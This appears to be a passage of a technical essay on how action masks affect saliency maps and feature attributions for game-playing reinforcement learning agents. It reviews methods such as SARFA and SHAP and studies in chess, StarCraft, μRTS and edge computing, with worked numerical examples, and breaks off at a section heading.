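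A real state with the same set of legal actions is a safer baseline. If each rule compares one numerical input with a threshold, and both states are on the same side of every threshold, then so is every point on the straight line between them. The kept and recomputed masks then agree along the whole line, and completeness holds for both. The result still depends on the choice of baseline and on the use of a straight line, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as one of the method's assumptions.

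### How SARFA compares chess moves

Perturbation maps don't use derivatives. They change part of the input and measure how the agent's output changes. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed one for chess, Go and Atari games called SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. For a chess move, it works as follows:

1. Remove one piece from the board.
2. Get the agent's action values for both positions, and keep only the moves that are legal in both.
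3. Apply a softmax to the values of those moves in each position. Let Δp be the amount by which the explained move's share falls when the piece is gone.
4. Leave out the explained move and apply a softmax to the others. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two resulting distributions, a measure of how much they differ, and let K = 1 / (1 + D).
5. Score the piece as 2KΔp / (K + Δp), the harmonic mean of K and Δp.

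The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A piece with a Δp of 0.4 scores 0.57 if the other moves keep their relative shares (K = 1), but only 0.27 if those shares change a lot (K = 0.2).

Puri and colleagues illustrate this with a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's own queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so Δp is small and the queen gets a low score. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move better, which reduces the explained move's share, but D is large and K is small, so the pawn also scores low. A white knight that protects the bishop's destination scores high because removing it makes only the explained move much worse.

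The rule in step 2 is necessary for agents that give values only to legal moves, such as Stockfish, the chess program used in these experiments. But it also excludes some real effects on the agent's choice from the score. Suppose we use the worker's logits as action values, and removing the enemy makes attack illegal. Only harvest and move are legal in both states, and harvest's share of the probability between them is 2/3 before and after, so Δp and the enemy's score are both zero. Yet the worker's actual probability of harvesting rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

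The calculation also leaves out moves that become legal only when a piece is removed. If removing a piece opens a line for a rook, the rook's new moves are ignored, even if one of them is now the best move on the board. The explained move's original share can also differ from piece to piece, because each removal leaves a different set of moves to compare. The scores of two pieces on the same map may therefore be based on different alternatives to the explained move.

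### When the explained move becomes illegal

Removing a piece can make the explained move illegal. This always happens when the removed piece is the one that makes the move. It can also happen when the move is a pawn capture and the removed piece is the one being captured, or when the removal exposes the player's own king to check. The explained move is then missing from the set in step 2, so Δp is undefined.

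Puri and colleagues don't give a rule for this case. In one of their examples, White sacrifices a queen, and the published map highlights the queen that makes the move, a rook and a bishop. Their program therefore seems to give at least some of these pieces a high score.

One option is to set the move's probability to zero after the removal, so that Δp equals its original probability. With K = 1, the moving piece would score 0.95 if the agent originally gave the move a probability of 0.9, and 0.46 if it gave 0.3. The scores differ only because of the agent's original preference, since the move is equally impossible in both cases. A fixed score of 1 avoids this but puts "the move can't happen without this piece" on the same scale as "the move is worse without this piece". Showing pieces that the move requires in a separate color would distinguish the two.

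SARFA can't score kings because it scores a piece by removing it, and a position without a king is illegal. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* avoids this problem by moving pieces to other squares as well as removing them. But moving a piece changes the legal moves too, and the explained move may no longer be available from the new square.

In a study by Puri and colleagues, 40 chess players solved 72.41% of puzzles with SARFA's maps and 56.67% with no map. The study compared saliency formulas, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how the program handles legality. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) cautions that user studies alone may measure how convincing a map looks instead of how well it reflects the agent's reasoning.

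Another test bears more directly on legality. Puri and colleagues took 100 puzzles in which experts had marked the important pieces, removed a random unmarked piece from each, and redrew the maps. The maps' agreement with the experts stayed at 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is mild evidence that small changes to the legal moves don't disturb SARFA much, although the test removed only pieces that were unlikely to matter.

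### Shapley values and impossible states

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature joins the others, over every order in which the features could join. Shapley values use differences between outputs instead of derivatives, so they add up to the full change even if the output jumps. When only the worker's bank balance differs from the baseline, the balance's Shapley value with a recomputed mask is the full 1.17, compared with 0.26 for integrated gradients.

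The method needs an output for every mixture of features, even impossible ones. If the worker has the extra "build allowed" input, we might compare a state with 90 minerals and a flag of 0 to one with 150 minerals and a flag of 1. Two of the four mixtures are impossible: 150 minerals with building forbidden, and 90 minerals with building allowed. A mask computed from the mineral count and one computed from the flag would disagree in both, and the game's rules don't determine which is right because the game never produces such a state.

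*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to explain a chess engine's estimate of White's chance of winning. Each piece except the kings is a feature. Some subsets of pieces give illegal positions, such as one where the player to move is already giving checkmate. In these cases, the program switches the side to move, and if the position is still invalid, it assigns a value of 0.5, as for a draw.

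This fallback can change the scores. Suppose each side has one piece besides its king, and White's chance of winning is 0.5 with both pieces, 0.9 with only White's, 0.1 with only Black's and 0.5 with neither. The Shapley values are then 0.4 for White's piece and −0.4 for Black's. If the position with only Black's piece were invalid and received 0.5 instead, the values would be 0.2 and −0.2. These still sum to zero, the correct total, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

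Spinnato's output is a single estimate of the game's result, so it needs no mask. Explaining a choice of move would require a set of legal moves for every subset of pieces, and in many subsets the piece being moved would be missing. The number of subsets also doubles with each added piece, and Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, or 16,384 subsets.

### Testing saliency claims by changing the game

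Besides altering the input to produce a saliency map, researchers can alter the game to test conclusions drawn from one. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested claims of this kind with Toybox, a version of Atari games whose state researchers can edit.

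One claim was that agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, learn to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks, because saliency maps often highlight them. If so, a tunnel should stay salient when the whole brick pattern moves sideways, but its saliency weakened when the pattern moved left and grew stronger when it moved right.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. When Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, the agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as before. Moving enemies closer to the player also had almost no effect on how salient the enemies were. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them without experiments.

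They distinguish edits that preserve the concept being tested from "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. An edit that accidentally changed which actions are legal would be a fat-hand intervention. Atari agents always have the same joystick commands, so the problem didn't arise in these experiments, but it could easily arise in a game that masks invalid actions.

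Suppose a map suggests that the worker's network responds to enemies, and a researcher tests this by removing the enemy. Attack becomes illegal, and the probability of harvesting rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A network that ignored enemies would show the same rise, because the mask would still remove attack. The saliency map isn't a reliable test either, because making attack illegal changes harvest's log-probability map from (1, −0.5, 0) to (0.67, 0, 0). The enemy's entry becomes zero even though the network hasn't changed.

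Running both networks again with the original mask shows how they differ. Removing the enemy lowers the attack logit by 2 in the worker's network, which raises harvest's probability to 0.64, while the probability stays at 0.5 in the network that ignores enemies. The researcher could instead move the enemy to another square within attack range, which keeps attack legal.

Blurring a few pixels of the screen usually avoids this problem. Atrey and colleagues classify such edits as distortions, which change the image but not the game. The environment computes the mask from the game, so recomputing it gives the same mask.

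### Keeping, recomputing and intersecting

The table compares the three ways of choosing a mask for the worker. It assumes that "minerals nearby" and "enemy nearby" both start at 1 and become 0 when removed, and that harvesting requires minerals nearby. Each cell gives the probability of harvest before and after the removal.

| Change to the state | Keep the mask | Recompute the mask | Use actions legal in both |
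|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the enemy (attack becomes illegal) | 0.5 → 0.64 | 0.5 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Raise the bank to 110 minerals (build becomes legal) | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.155 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Remove the minerals nearby (harvest becomes illegal) | 0.5 → 0.12 | 0.5 → 0 | undefined |

Keeping the original mask measures how the network's relative scores for the actions that were legal in the original state respond to the input. It works for any input, including an all-zero baseline, and preserves completeness. However, it may use scores for actions that are illegal in the altered state, and masked training put little constraint on those scores. For example, the 0.64 in the first row depends on the network's score for attacking an enemy that isn't there.

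Recomputing the mask for the altered input shows how the whole agent, including the mask, would behave if the change really happened. This is the right choice for questions such as "Would the worker still harvest if it had 110 minerals?" However, the altered input must correspond to a real state, and gradients along a path from the baseline to the input miss the jumps in action probabilities where the mask changes.

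Using only the actions legal in both states shows whether the network's preferences among those actions change. The result doesn't include the effect of gaining or losing an action, and it is undefined when the explained action becomes illegal.

The share of a change attributed to the rules depends on whether the input or the mask is changed first, so a report that splits the change this way has to state the order. When the enemy disappears, harvest's log-probability rises by 0.29 in total. Subtracting the kept-mask result from the recomputed one corresponds to changing the input first, which attributes 0.24 to the network and 0.04 to the rules, with the remainder due to rounding. Changing the mask first attributes all 0.29 to the rules, because attack's score no longer matters once attack is illegal.

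## How do masks affect saliency for commands made of several choices?

When a command consists of several choices, the saliency map of its log-probability is the sum of one map per choice, and each choice can have its own mask. A choice with only one legal option adds nothing to the sum. The sum should also leave out any choice the game does not use.

### From one choice to several

In the interface that *StarCraft II* introduced, a command is a function, such as "move", followed by the arguments that the function requires. Moving takes two arguments: whether to queue the order, and a point on the screen. Doing nothing takes none. With about 300 functions and 13 types of argument, a single list of all complete commands would need millions of entries. The chain rule of probability avoids this by multiplying the probabilities of successive choices:

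π(command) = π(function) × π(first argument, given the function) × π(second argument, given the function and the first argument) × ...

The agents in that paper used a simpler version that chose the function and all its arguments independently. AlphaStar, the agent in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), makes each choice depend on the earlier ones. It chooses an action type, the units that will carry it out, a target, whether to queue or repeat the order, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. Together, these choices give about 10²⁶ possible commands at each step.

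*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of AlphaStar that makes seven choices in a fixed order. The network turns each choice into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses it to compute the next choice. Selecting units takes 64 successive draws.

A designer can mask any of the choices that make up a command, but many masks cover only some of them. For example, the 2017 StarCraft II agents masked only the choice of function.

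### Eight choices in μRTS

μRTS commands have eight components. The table shows the number of options for each on the 24×24 map that Huang and Ontañón used, and which components their mask covered.

| Component | Options | Masked? | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source unit | 576 | yes | every command |
| Action type | 6 | no | every command |
| Move direction | 4 | no | move |
| Harvest direction | 4 | no | harvest |
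| Return direction | 4 | no | return |
| Produce direction | 4 | no | produce |
| Type of unit to produce | 7 | no | produce |
| Attack target | 576 | yes | attack |

These options combine into more than three billion commands, but the network needs only about 1,200 logits because it treats the components as independent.

In the harvesting task, usually only the base and one worker are valid source units. The masked saliency map for choosing the worker is then the probability of choosing the base times the difference between the two units' logit gradients. The other 574 logits have no effect on the map.

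### Adding up the maps

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so

∇ log π'(command) = Σ ∇ log π'(choice), with the sum over the choices that the command uses.

Each term is a masked softmax map like those in earlier sections, computed over the legal options for that choice with the earlier choices held fixed.

Suppose the worker must choose a target whenever it attacks, and its network has an extra input for the strength of each visible enemy. An enemy's strength lowers the attack logit at a rate of 2 and raises that enemy's target logit at a rate of 3. A stronger enemy therefore makes the worker less likely to attack, but more likely to target that enemy if it does. The masked probabilities of the action types are still 0.5 for harvest and 0.25 each for move and attack.

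If only enemy A is visible, the target choice is forced, so its map is zero even though the target logit responds to A's strength. The map for "attack A" then comes entirely from the action type: −1 for minerals nearby, 1.5 for enemy nearby, 0 for minerals banked and −1.5 for A's strength.

If a second enemy, B, is also visible and the two target logits are equal, the target choice adds a contrast between the enemies.

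| Explained output | Minerals nearby | Enemy nearby | Minerals banked | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action type: attack | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Target: A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Whole command: attack A | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The separate maps show that A's strength affects both choices, in opposite directions. If A's strength rises by 0.01, the probability of attacking falls from 0.25 to about 0.246, and A's share of the attacks rises from 0.5 to about 0.507. The probability of the whole command stays at about 0.125, so A's strength appears not to matter in the last row.

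The summed map is correct for the command's probability, but an input that affects neither choice looks the same in it as one whose effects cancel. It also doesn't show that B's strength has an entry of −3 because increasing it makes both attacking and choosing A less likely. Separate maps show an input's effect on each choice, and they can still be added to get the summed map.

The components may also have been trained differently. In some of their agents, Mathieu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the function and the delay, and took the other arguments from a policy trained to imitate human players. Adding the saliency maps for such an agent's function and target choices hides the fact that the function output was trained to win games and the target output to copy people.

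The log-odds maps for separate choices don't sum to the log-odds map for the whole command. For "attack A", which has a probability of 0.125, the command's log-odds map is the bottom row divided by 0.875 (1 − 0.125). The separate maps are still useful for comparing options within one choice.

The gaps between unmasked and masked maps add up across the choices in a command. Suppose a μRTS produce command uses four choices, and the unmasked policy gives illegal options a total probability of 0.2 at each one, whatever the earlier choices were. Without masks, all four choices would be legal only 41% of the time, and the unmasked map of the command would include four gaps, one for each choice.

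### Masks that depend on earlier choices

The legal options for one choice often depend on another. Huang and colleagues built this dependence into Unit Action Simulation, one of their two μRTS interfaces. The agent first samples a source unit, and the program then retrieves a 78-entry mask for that unit's action types and arguments from the game. A worker can harvest but a base can't, so the mask for the action type depends on which unit the agent sampled, even if the network computes all the logits independently.

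A saliency program must use the same earlier choices as the agent. If it reruns the policy and samples a new unit, the saliency map may be for a different command under a different mask. Recording each choice and its mask during play avoids this problem.

Gradients don't pass through a sampled choice. When the agent samples "attack", for example, the network looks up that action's embedding in a table. A tiny change to the inputs changes the probability of sampling "attack", but it doesn't change the embedding once "attack" has been sampled. The target map therefore shows which inputs favored target A over target B, given that the worker was attacking. The action type's map shows how the inputs affected the decision to attack, so the sum of the maps includes that effect too.

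A saliency map for the sampled command alone is incomplete if the question is about the target regardless of the action type, because it leaves out other commands with the same target. Suppose both moving and attacking can target the same point. The probability that the agent targets this point is the sum of the two commands' probabilities, and the gradient of that total is the sum of their saliency maps, each weighted by its command's probability.

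Choosing a group of units raises a similar problem, because the order in which they are drawn doesn't affect the game. Suppose an agent draws two of three marines, A, B and C, without repeats, and A is twice as likely to be drawn first as either B or C. The probability of drawing A and then B is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, while the probability of drawing B and then A is 0.25 × 0.67, or 0.17. Both orders select the same pair, so a saliency map for one of them partly reflects the agent's preference about order. Adding the two probabilities before taking the logarithm removes this preference from the map, but the number of orders grows too quickly for this to work with large groups.

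Unit Action Simulation also gives orders to several units one after another. After each order, it simulates the game state with that order issued and calls the policy again. The second unit's saliency map therefore describes a simulated state that includes the first unit's order, not the actual state at the start of the turn. A program that adds the two maps should at least note that they describe different states.

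### Arguments that the game ignores

Huang and colleagues encode "move south" for a worker at column 3, row 2 of a 16×16 map as the numbers 35, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The first three give the worker's square, the move action and the direction. The game ignores the last five, because they specify how to harvest, return resources, produce or attack.

The training formula in Huang and Ontañón adds the log-probabilities of all eight components, including the ignored ones. An ignored choice doesn't affect the reward, and its gradient averages to zero over many draws, so it only adds noise to training. A saliency map explains a single command, so the noise doesn't average out.

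Suppose the worker harvests, but its network also draws an attack target that the game ignores. With both enemies visible, these are the maps for harvesting:

| Ignored target | Minerals nearby | Enemy nearby | Minerals banked | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A included | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B included | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

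The worker does the same thing in all three rows. Including the ignored target makes one enemy's strength look like the main reason for harvesting, and a random draw determines which enemy it is.

AlphaStar's commands need the same care because, as Vinyals and colleagues note, the game may ignore some fields, depending on the action type. In the version with seven choices, no function uses both a target unit and a target point, so every command has at least one unused argument.

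Huang and colleagues' other interface, Gridnet, outputs an order for every square of the game map, and the game ignores orders for squares that don't contain one of the player's units. In their example, the player has two workers and a base on a 4×5 map, so Gridnet outputs 20 orders and the game carries out three. A saliency map of the whole turn should include only those three orders.

A program should drop the log-probabilities of unused choices before adding the rest, rather than multiply them by zero. If a unit can't move, its mask may mark every direction as illegal. The direction's log-probability can then be undefined, and it stays undefined when multiplied by zero.

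### When a mask covers only some choices

Huang and Ontañón's mask doesn't cover the direction choices. Suppose a worker is in the top left corner of the game map, where it can't move north or west, and its four direction logits are equal. If an input raises only the logit for north, at a rate of 1, the input's entry in the saliency map for moving east is −0.25. A full mask would leave only east and south, so the entry would be zero.

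The −0.25 is correct for the agent with the partial mask, because that agent can choose north and waste the command. Post-mask saliency should use the mask the agent plays with, including its gaps, because adding the missing rules only when drawing the map would describe a different agent.

Gaps in the target mask can change the map of a whole command. In the earlier case where only enemy A is visible, the target list might also have an unmasked empty slot. If that slot's logit is constant and equal to A's, half of the worker's attacks have no target. The target choice is no longer forced, and it adds 1.5 to the entry for A's strength. This cancels the −1.5 from the action type, so A's strength disappears from the map of "attack A".

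Separate masks can't enforce some rules. For example, one of the 2017 StarCraft II agents chose the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point independently. If the only legal targets were (1, 2) and (3, 4), separate masks would have to allow 1 and 3 horizontally and 2 and 4 vertically, so the agent could still choose (1, 4) or (3, 2). Choosing the coordinates in order, with the second mask depending on the first coordinate, would prevent this.

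Experiments suggest that the choices a mask doesn't cover can matter a lot. Huang and colleagues found that masking only the action type made little difference to their μRTS agents, while masking the arguments as well improved performance considerably. They suggest that this may explain why masking had less dramatic effects in StarCraft II, where the mask covered only the function. Even there, the benefit depended on the task. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) found masking crucial for learning a mini-game about building marines. These results concern performance, but they show that a "masked" agent may still have many invalid options, which also enter its saliency maps.

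Sometimes the best output to explain combines several commands. Vinyals and colleagues point out that different StarCraft actions can lead to similar or even identical behavior. If someone asks why the worker in the corner stayed where it was, the relevant output is the sum of the probabilities of doing nothing, trying to move north and trying to move west.

### Averages over a team

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles for testing teams of agents, each unit chooses its own action. A living unit can attack only enemies within range. A dead unit's only legal action is to do nothing, so its masked saliency map is zero.

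This affects any map averaged over the team. Suppose five units each have an entry of −1 for an enemy's health, and then three of them die. If the survivors' maps don't change, the average over all five shrinks from −1 to −0.4. The team appears to respond less to the enemy's health, although the survivors respond as before. As with forced states in an average over a game, the remedy is to leave out the units that have no choice and report how many there were.

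Living units can also have different legal options. For a unit with no enemy in range, the comparison includes only non-attack options, such as moving in different directions. When an enemy comes into range, the comparison also includes attacking it. The average can therefore change because units moved, even if no logit gradient changed.

The mask in *Two-Bridge* allows each marine nine commands plus one attack for every living enemy, so a marine has 12 options when three enemies are alive. The mask doesn't depend on range, so marines near and far from the fighting have the same attack options, but each marine loses one when an enemy dies.

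Averaging saliency maps across units can also hide disagreement between them. If one unit attacks enemy A and another attacks enemy B, the units' target maps might be (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5) for the strengths of A and B. The average is zero for both enemies, even though both enemies' strengths influenced each unit's choice. Averaging absolute values would keep the size of the effect but lose which enemy each unit preferred, so a separate map for each unit is clearer.

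### Comparing whole commands

An explanation can also compare two complete commands. *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Pocius, Neal and Fern, 2019) does this for a StarCraft II task in which five friendly units repeatedly choose which of four enemy groups to attack. Each action is a complete command that includes the target. The explained output is the difference in expected reward between two actions, split by the source of the reward. In the paper's example, the agent attacks the bottom left group instead of the top left one mainly because it expects more reward from damaging marines.

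The reward differences show which rewards favored the choice, not which input features did. Pocius and colleagues preferred this explanation partly because they consider saliency maps hard for ordinary users to interpret and unable to explain long-term effects. They didn't test whether users understood reward differences better than saliency maps.

A gradient map can make the same kind of comparison. The log-probability of "attack A" minus that of "attack B" equals the difference between the two target logits, because both commands have the same action type. The gradient map of this difference is 3 for A's strength, −3 for B's strength and zero for every other input.

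If the commands have different action types, the target doesn't cancel out. Comparing "attack A" with "harvest" gives −2 for minerals nearby, 2 for enemy nearby, 0 for minerals banked, −0.5 for A's strength and −3.5 for B's strength. The last two values reflect both the choice to attack and the choice of A over B. To explain only why the worker attacked instead of harvesting, the comparison should use just the action types, which gives −2 for each enemy's strength.

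## Does training with a mask change which features the policy relies on?

Training with a mask probably does change which features a policy relies on, because it removes the direct incentive to learn what makes an action illegal. Two studies from 2026 found differences consistent with this, one in feature attributions and the other in a network's internal activations. Neither computed gradient maps, and both leave out details that affect what their results mean.

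### A mask in training and a mask in the map

Applying a mask when computing a saliency map determines which logits enter the explained output but leaves the network unchanged. Training with a mask produces a different network because the mask affects every weight update. A fair comparison of training with and without a mask therefore requires computing saliency maps for the same output in both networks.

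Suppose a second worker trained without a mask and got a penalty whenever it tried to build without enough minerals. Its logits for the legal actions match the original worker's, but it gives build a probability of only 0.1 in the current state, and its build logit rises with the bank balance at a rate of 10 instead of 4. The table shows both workers' saliency maps for harvest. The bank's share is the size of its entry divided by the total size of all three entries.

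| Worker | Unmasked log-probability | Bank's share | Masked log-probability | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a mask | (1.5, −0.25, −2) | 53% | (1, −0.5, 0) | 0% |
| Trained with a penalty | (1.1, −0.45, −1) | 39% | (1, −0.5, 0) | 0% |

The masked maps are identical. In the unmasked maps, the bank has a smaller share for the worker that learned the rule, even though that worker's build logit responds more steeply to the bank. This is because the map multiplies the response by the probability of build, and the penalty reduced that probability. If the probability were 0.01, the bank's share would be 6%. A small share therefore doesn't prove that a network has failed to learn a rule.

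Someone could also compare the first worker's masked map with the second worker's unmasked map, since the second worker never used a mask. The bank's share would then be 0% for the first worker and 39% for the second, even though their masked maps are the same.

### How training treats an illegal logit

An agent without a mask sometimes tries an illegal action and earns less reward than a legal one would have earned. Zabounidis and colleagues show that the average policy gradient update to an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage. The advantage is the action's expected return minus the policy's average return in that state. If the original worker chooses build with probability 0.5, and build has an expected return of 0 while every legal action has an expected return of 1, the average return is 0.5 and build's advantage is −0.5. The average update to the build logit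 is then 0.5 × −0.5, or −0.25.

This push occurs only when the worker has too few minerals for a building. To lower the build logit only in those states, the network has to respond to the bank balance. Masked training doesn't directly update the logit of an illegal action, so the network learns to use the bank balance only if it helps with choices among legal actions, including whether to build when the worker has enough minerals.

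Under naive masking, the agent still acts from π', but training differentiates log π, whose derivative with respect to the build logit is −0.5 when the agent harvests. The update therefore lowers the build logit when harvesting goes better than expected and raises it when harvesting goes worse. These updates depend on the outcome of the legal action, and the agent never observes the result of trying to build.

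Many training programs subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average return, from each return. If the baseline is exact, the resulting advantages average zero over the sampled actions, so the updates to the build logit cancel out on average. Without a baseline, positive returns push the logits of illegal actions down.

| Training method | Average update to the build logit |
|---|---|
| No mask, with build worth 0 | −0.25 |
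| Full masking | 0 |
| Naive masking, no baseline | −0.5 |
| Naive masking, exact baseline | 0 |

The last two rows assume that every legal action returns 1. They describe a single update from the worker's current policy, so they don't cover every effect of reusing the same data for several updates.

In *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hou and colleagues show that the naive gradient is equivalent to optimizing the masked and unmasked policies in parallel. They also propose an off-policy method that samples from the masked policy but optimizes the unmasked one. After experiments in μRTS, they recommend the off-policy method for most tasks and the combined objective for more complex ones.

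### Adding an incentive to learn the rules

In *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing*, Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026) use off-policy masking to train agents that assign routes and frequencies to traffic in optical networks. The method weights each update by the ratio of the action's unmasked probability to its masked probability. For every legal action, this ratio starts at 1 − m, where m is the total probability the unmasked policy gives to illegal actions, so the weights approach zero as m approaches 1. Doherty and colleagues report that this can make training unstable because the method doesn't by itself encourage the policy to favor legal actions.

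One of their three remedies adds a loss of −log(1 − m), the term from the illegal-mass identity with its sign reversed. For the worker, reducing this loss pushes the build logit down at a rate of 0.5. The job-shop paper's penalty, which is proportional to m, pushes it down at only 0.25 when the constant of proportionality is 1. The difference is larger when the network is badly wrong. If build had a probability of 0.99, the rates would be 0.99 and about 0.01.

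When Doherty and colleagues replaced off-policy masking with ordinary masking, their agents failed to converge on networks of 100 and 143 nodes and blocked several times as many requests as a simple rule did. The researchers suggest that off-policy masking helps agents learn useful features, but they measured blocked requests, not the features.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* also predicts that its penalty will teach the network which actions are legal. Its ablation only compares training with and without a mask, so it doesn't test this prediction. The paper does usefully distinguish masks based on scheduling rules from masks based on machine breakdowns. Learning the rules could help an agent act without an external mask, but learning to predict the simulated breakdowns would not, because they are random outside events.

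### A comparison in edge computing

*Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of feature attributions. MEC stands for multi-access edge computing, in which servers near the users process their data. In the paper's simulation, vehicles on a 20-kilometer road need a server to run a safety application. The agent assigns each vehicle to a server or drops its request. An assignment is legal if the server has enough processing power, memory and disk space. When a vehicle must move to a new server, assigning it to its current one is also illegal.

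One group of agents trained with MaskablePPO and another with ordinary PPO plus a penalty for invalid actions. Both groups used the same network design and training settings, with five random seeds each. The masked agents reached a stable reward of about 280 after 500,000 steps. The penalty-trained agents needed about 900,000 steps and leveled off at 240 to 250. Their rate of invalid actions peaked near 65% and fell to about 3%.

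Sayegh and colleagues then applied SHAP to a shared set of states and divided the input features into two groups. Feasibility features included each server's free resources and the vehicle's demands, while optimization features included the vehicle's speed and its distance from each server. Feasibility features received 0.519 ± 0.056 of the total attribution in the masked agents and 0.597 ± 0.027 in the penalty-trained agents.

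The groups also responded differently to conditions outside their training range, which was two to five servers. With up to six servers, the masked agents accepted slightly more requests than the penalty-trained agents. With seven or more, which spread the same total capacity more thinly, the masked agents' acceptance rate fell sharply, while the penalty-trained agents' rate fell more gradually. Adding more vehicles produced a similar pattern. Sayegh and colleagues conclude that masking leaves part of the reasoning about feasibility outside the policy, which makes the policy more brittle.

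### How strong is the evidence from SHAP?

Sayegh and colleagues don't state which output SHAP explained, or whether they took the masked agents' output before or after the mask. In the worker example, this choice alone changes the bank's share from 53% to 0% in the same network. SHAP also evaluates altered inputs, and if the program recomputed the mask for each one, SHAP could credit free resources for changing which actions are legal even if the network didn't use them. The measured gap of about 8 percentage points could therefore come from training, the choice of output, or both.

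The ranges 0.519 ± 0.056 and 0.597 ± 0.027 overlap slightly, between 0.570 and 0.575, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. The paper doesn't define the ± figures. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.03 if they are standard deviations across the five seeds, and about 0.26 if they are standard errors.

The feasibility share also depends on how many features are counted as feasibility features. With h servers, the state has 6h + 10 numbers, of which 4h + 4 are feasibility features. If every number received equal attribution, the feasibility share would be 0.55 with two servers and 0.60 with five. The penalty-trained agents' share of 0.597 is close to this even spread, so it doesn't show that they concentrate on feasibility. The masked agents' lower share could still reflect a real difference between the two groups of agents.

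Some features could also belong in either group. A server's load counts as an optimization feature and its free capacity as a feasibility feature, but both indicate how busy the server is, so a network could use one in place of the other. Free capacity can also help the agent choose between two legal servers, so attribution to it doesn't necessarily mean the agent learned the rule. Sayegh and colleagues describe their grouping as "functional rather than strictly disjoint" and suggest testing other groupings.

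The scaling results are separate evidence that the two training methods produce different agents, but Sayegh and colleagues don't say whether the masked agents kept their mask in these tests. If the mask was off, illegal choices could explain much of the drop in acceptance, which would otherwise come from poor choices among legal actions. The difference matters to an operator who can always supply a mask, because the mask would prevent the illegal choices.

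A study could separate the two effects by explaining each group's policy on the same states with and without the mask. Comparing the groups with the mask applied to both or to neither would show the effect of training. Comparing the masked and unmasked explanations within a group would show how the mask itself changes the explanation.

### Internal features in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues examined the networks' internals rather than attributing outputs to inputs. They trained agents on Craftax and MiniHack Corridor-5, a navigation task with 11 actions. They focused on actions that are rarely legal but necessary for progress, such as descending a staircase in Craftax and opening a door in MiniHack.

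Researchers measured how strongly the activations of the encoder, the part of the network that all the logits share, correlated between states where a given action was legal and states where it was illegal. A high correlation means that the encoder represents the two kinds of state similarly. Under masked training, the correlation stayed at roughly 0.8 to 1.0. It fell to about 0.4 when the researchers added a classifier trained to predict which actions were legal.

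The effect was smaller early in training. Over the first 200 million of one billion steps, the correlation for the descend action was about 0.75 to 0.85 with masking alone and 0.65 to 0.7 with the classifier. The agent trained with masking alone also gave descending an unmasked probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was illegal. The illegal mass in those states therefore averaged at least that much, which is enough for an unmasked saliency map to differ greatly from a masked one.

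These correlations are indirect evidence about saliency. Suppose an encoder produces the activations (10, 0, 5, 1) in one state and (10, 0, 5, −1) in another. Their correlation is 0.98, but a logit that multiplies the last activation by 3 differs by 6 between the states. A network can therefore respond strongly to legality even when most of its activations barely change. A more direct test would freeze the masked agent's encoder and train a simple classifier on its activations. If the classifier predicted legality well, the activations would contain information about legality, though the policy might still not use it.

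### Why unmasked training also separated the features

Training without a mask also lowered the correlation for some actions, to about 0.3 for descending. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to policy collapse rather than to the agent having learned the rules. Early in training, an agent mostly visits states without a staircase, where trying to descend wastes a step. Each update that makes descending less likely in those states also affects the policy in other states, because they share network weights.

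For a simplified network with fixed features, the researchers prove that the probability of such an action in a state the agent hasn't reached is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total amount by which training has lowered the action's logit there. With Craftax's 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or about 0.023. In the experiment, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. If the bound were exact, that would require K to exceed about 5.4. Masked training avoids this problem because it doesn't lower the logit in states where descending is illegal.

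The collapse is well documented, but it may not be the only reason the features separated. An unmasked agent has an incentive to learn when descending works, since trying it elsewhere wastes a step. The best unmasked agents eventually earned an average return of 43.9, close to the 45.6 of masked agents with the same network design, so they must have learned to use many actions in the right states. In another run, which combined unmasked training with a classifier, the correlation fell from about 0.75 to 0.3 just as the probability of descending recovered. The features can therefore separate when an agent gets better at using an action, as well as when it suppresses the action.

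### Returns with true and predicted masks

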